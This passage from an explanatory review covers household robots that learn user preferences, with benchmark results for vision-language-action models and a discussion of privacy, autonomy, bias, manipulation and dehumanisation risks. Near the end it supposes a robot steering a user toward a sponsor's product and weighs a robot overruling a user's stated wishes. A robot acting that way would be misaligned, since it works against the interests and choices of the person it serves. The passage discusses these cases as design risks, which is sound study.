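The system adapts to change by training only on data from the past seven days. If Ines's back recovers and she starts picking things up herself, the system stops using her old requests within a week or so. But if she makes few requests in a week, the robot has little to learn from.

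It is also slow. With the more thorough setting, the language model took about a minute on average to generate its suggestions. A faster setting cut this to 20–24 seconds, but it produced a suitable suggestion in 25 of 30 trials, down from 29. Ines still makes the final choice, so a bad suggestion wastes her time but doesn't make the robot do the wrong job.

### When the preference is in the instruction

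A robot that has correctly identified a preference may still be unable to carry it out. The LIBERO-PeRM benchmark isolates this problem by stating the preference in the instruction. Li and colleagues used it to test six vision-language-action models. The task and the preference are scored separately, but a run gets credit for the preference only if the task succeeds, so the two scores are not fully independent.

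The table shows the results for the strongest model, π0.5, before any training on preferences. When the instruction included no preference, it completed 97.6% of the tasks.

| Kind of preference | Example | Task success | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Avoid part of the table | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| Skill | Turn the mug's handle outward | 100% | 25.0% |
| User profile | Choose a coaster to protect the table | 19.1% | 19.1% |

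For motion and skill preferences, the arm nearly always finished the task but seldom did it as asked. Each run gets a grade of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well it followed the preference. Both satisfaction scores are a quarter of the success rate, as one would expect if every successful run had earned ¼. With a user profile, the preference changes which object or place is correct, so ignoring it usually makes the whole task fail.

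Training on demonstrations helped a great deal in familiar scenes, where task success reached 85.0% and satisfaction 82.5%. When the researchers changed the layout, the figures fell to 37.5% and 28.4%. Dividing satisfaction by success gives the average grade for successful runs, about 0.97 in familiar layouts and 0.76 in new ones. In a rearranged kitchen, then, the trained arm mainly struggled to complete the task, but it also followed preferences less reliably when it succeeded.

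Li and colleagues also tested indirect wording, such as saying that guests will use the items immediately, instead of telling the robot to speed up. A model trained only on demonstrations with preferences reached 42.6% satisfaction, and one trained on a mixture that included ordinary demonstrations reached 70.1%. However, the mixture lowered success on tasks with motion preferences from 90.0% to 66.9%.

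The robot did worse when a preference conflicted with the task. It was supposed to put the task first, but it did so in 33.3% of trials, followed the preference instead in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%. A household robot needs to prioritize more reliably than this, especially if the task is to bring someone's medicine.

Li and colleagues list two limits of LIBERO-PeRM: it doesn't test whether a robot can infer an unstated preference from a person's history, or whether it can handle preferences that change over time. CLIPR's tests do cover inferring preferences, but they end once the system has picked an action from a list, so they don't test whether a robot can carry that action out. Ines's robot would have to infer what she wants and then do it, and it could fail at either stage.

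### Letting people read what the robot has stored

A written rule shows a person what the robot has concluded before it acts. The participant whose 2 pm limit became "after lunch" could correct the rule in seconds if she saw it. She couldn't do that with the three latent factors that collaborative filtering assigns to a person. GATE's transcript is readable, but it contains only what she said, and the language model interprets it again for every request.

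Andriella and colleagues argue that people should be able to review and override a robot's behaviour, and to see and delete the data behind it. They emphasise that people also need to see the robot's inferences. Ines may not mind a log of her drinks, but she might object if the robot inferred from it that she sleeps badly. They also recommend signals that show when the robot is recording, explanations on request, and settings that let people allow more sensing in some situations than in others.

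Reading a list of rules doesn't reveal every mistake. A person might approve "Avoid caffeine after lunch" and notice the problem only when the robot brings iced tea under that rule. People are also unlikely to notice a missing rule. The robot could make checking easier by showing what each rule would change, for example that it would refuse Ines a coffee at one o'clock. CLIPR tests its own rule revisions against a person's past choices and may reject them, but the robot shouldn't do this with edits Ines makes herself.

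If a robot stores Ines's preferences as a readable list, her housemates could open it and learn about her diet, health or religion. Andriella and colleagues note that bystanders can infer such information even without seeing the list, from how the robot treats her. If it serves wine to everyone but Ines, guests may draw conclusions about her health or religion. A mobile robot can also collect data about visitors who never agreed to it.

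### The risks of a robot that adapts to one person

Andriella and colleagues examine five risks: privacy, loss of autonomy, biased user models, manipulation and dehumanisation. Their analysis draws on three workshops, debates among 16 experts and earlier research, so it explains how these harms could arise but doesn't measure how often they do.

A robot's help can erode someone's autonomy. If a robot always brings a drink before Ines thinks of one, she may gradually stop choosing. The usual measures of success would not reveal this. CLIPR, for example, calculates its accuracy from the user's feedback, so if Ines accepted whatever it brought, its score would rise to 100%. Andriella and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure people's independence and confidence in their own abilities over time, and want robots to get approval before giving some kinds of unrequested help.

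A biased user model can reinforce itself in a similar way. If the model lists iced tea as Ines's preference, the robot will offer her iced tea, and each glass she accepts counts as more evidence. The robot can avoid this by occasionally offering something else, as Mini does. But unpredictability can distress some people, including some autistic children, so Andriella and colleagues recommend introducing changes gradually for them, with carers' help where appropriate.

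Whether a robot's influence is manipulation depends on whose interests it serves. If Ines wants to cut down on coffee, a robot that suggests tea is helping her. If the manufacturer has a deal with a tea company, the same suggestion may be manipulation, and a detailed profile of Ines would help the robot choose when to make it. Andriella and colleagues review several studies in which people responded more strongly to a physical robot than to a character on a screen, though the findings on trust are mixed.

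Dehumanisation means treating a person as a profile to optimise, and it can happen even when the profile is accurate. A robot might time an old man's meals and medicines perfectly and still leave him feeling like a task on a list. Andriella and colleagues acknowledge that concern about this risk so far rests more on conceptual arguments than on empirical evidence.

Even when people control a robot's rules, what someone asks for can conflict with what she needs. Andriella and colleagues give the example of a person with diabetes who wants to eat many popsicles. A robot that always obeys could harm her, but one that keeps overruling her treats her like a child. They recommend that designers work out such cases in advance with users, medical experts and ethicists. If Ines's doctor has forbidden caffeine, the robot should store that rule separately from her tastes, so that neither an update the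 robot learns nor a casual remark can delete it. Someone still has to decide whether Ines herself may delete the rule.
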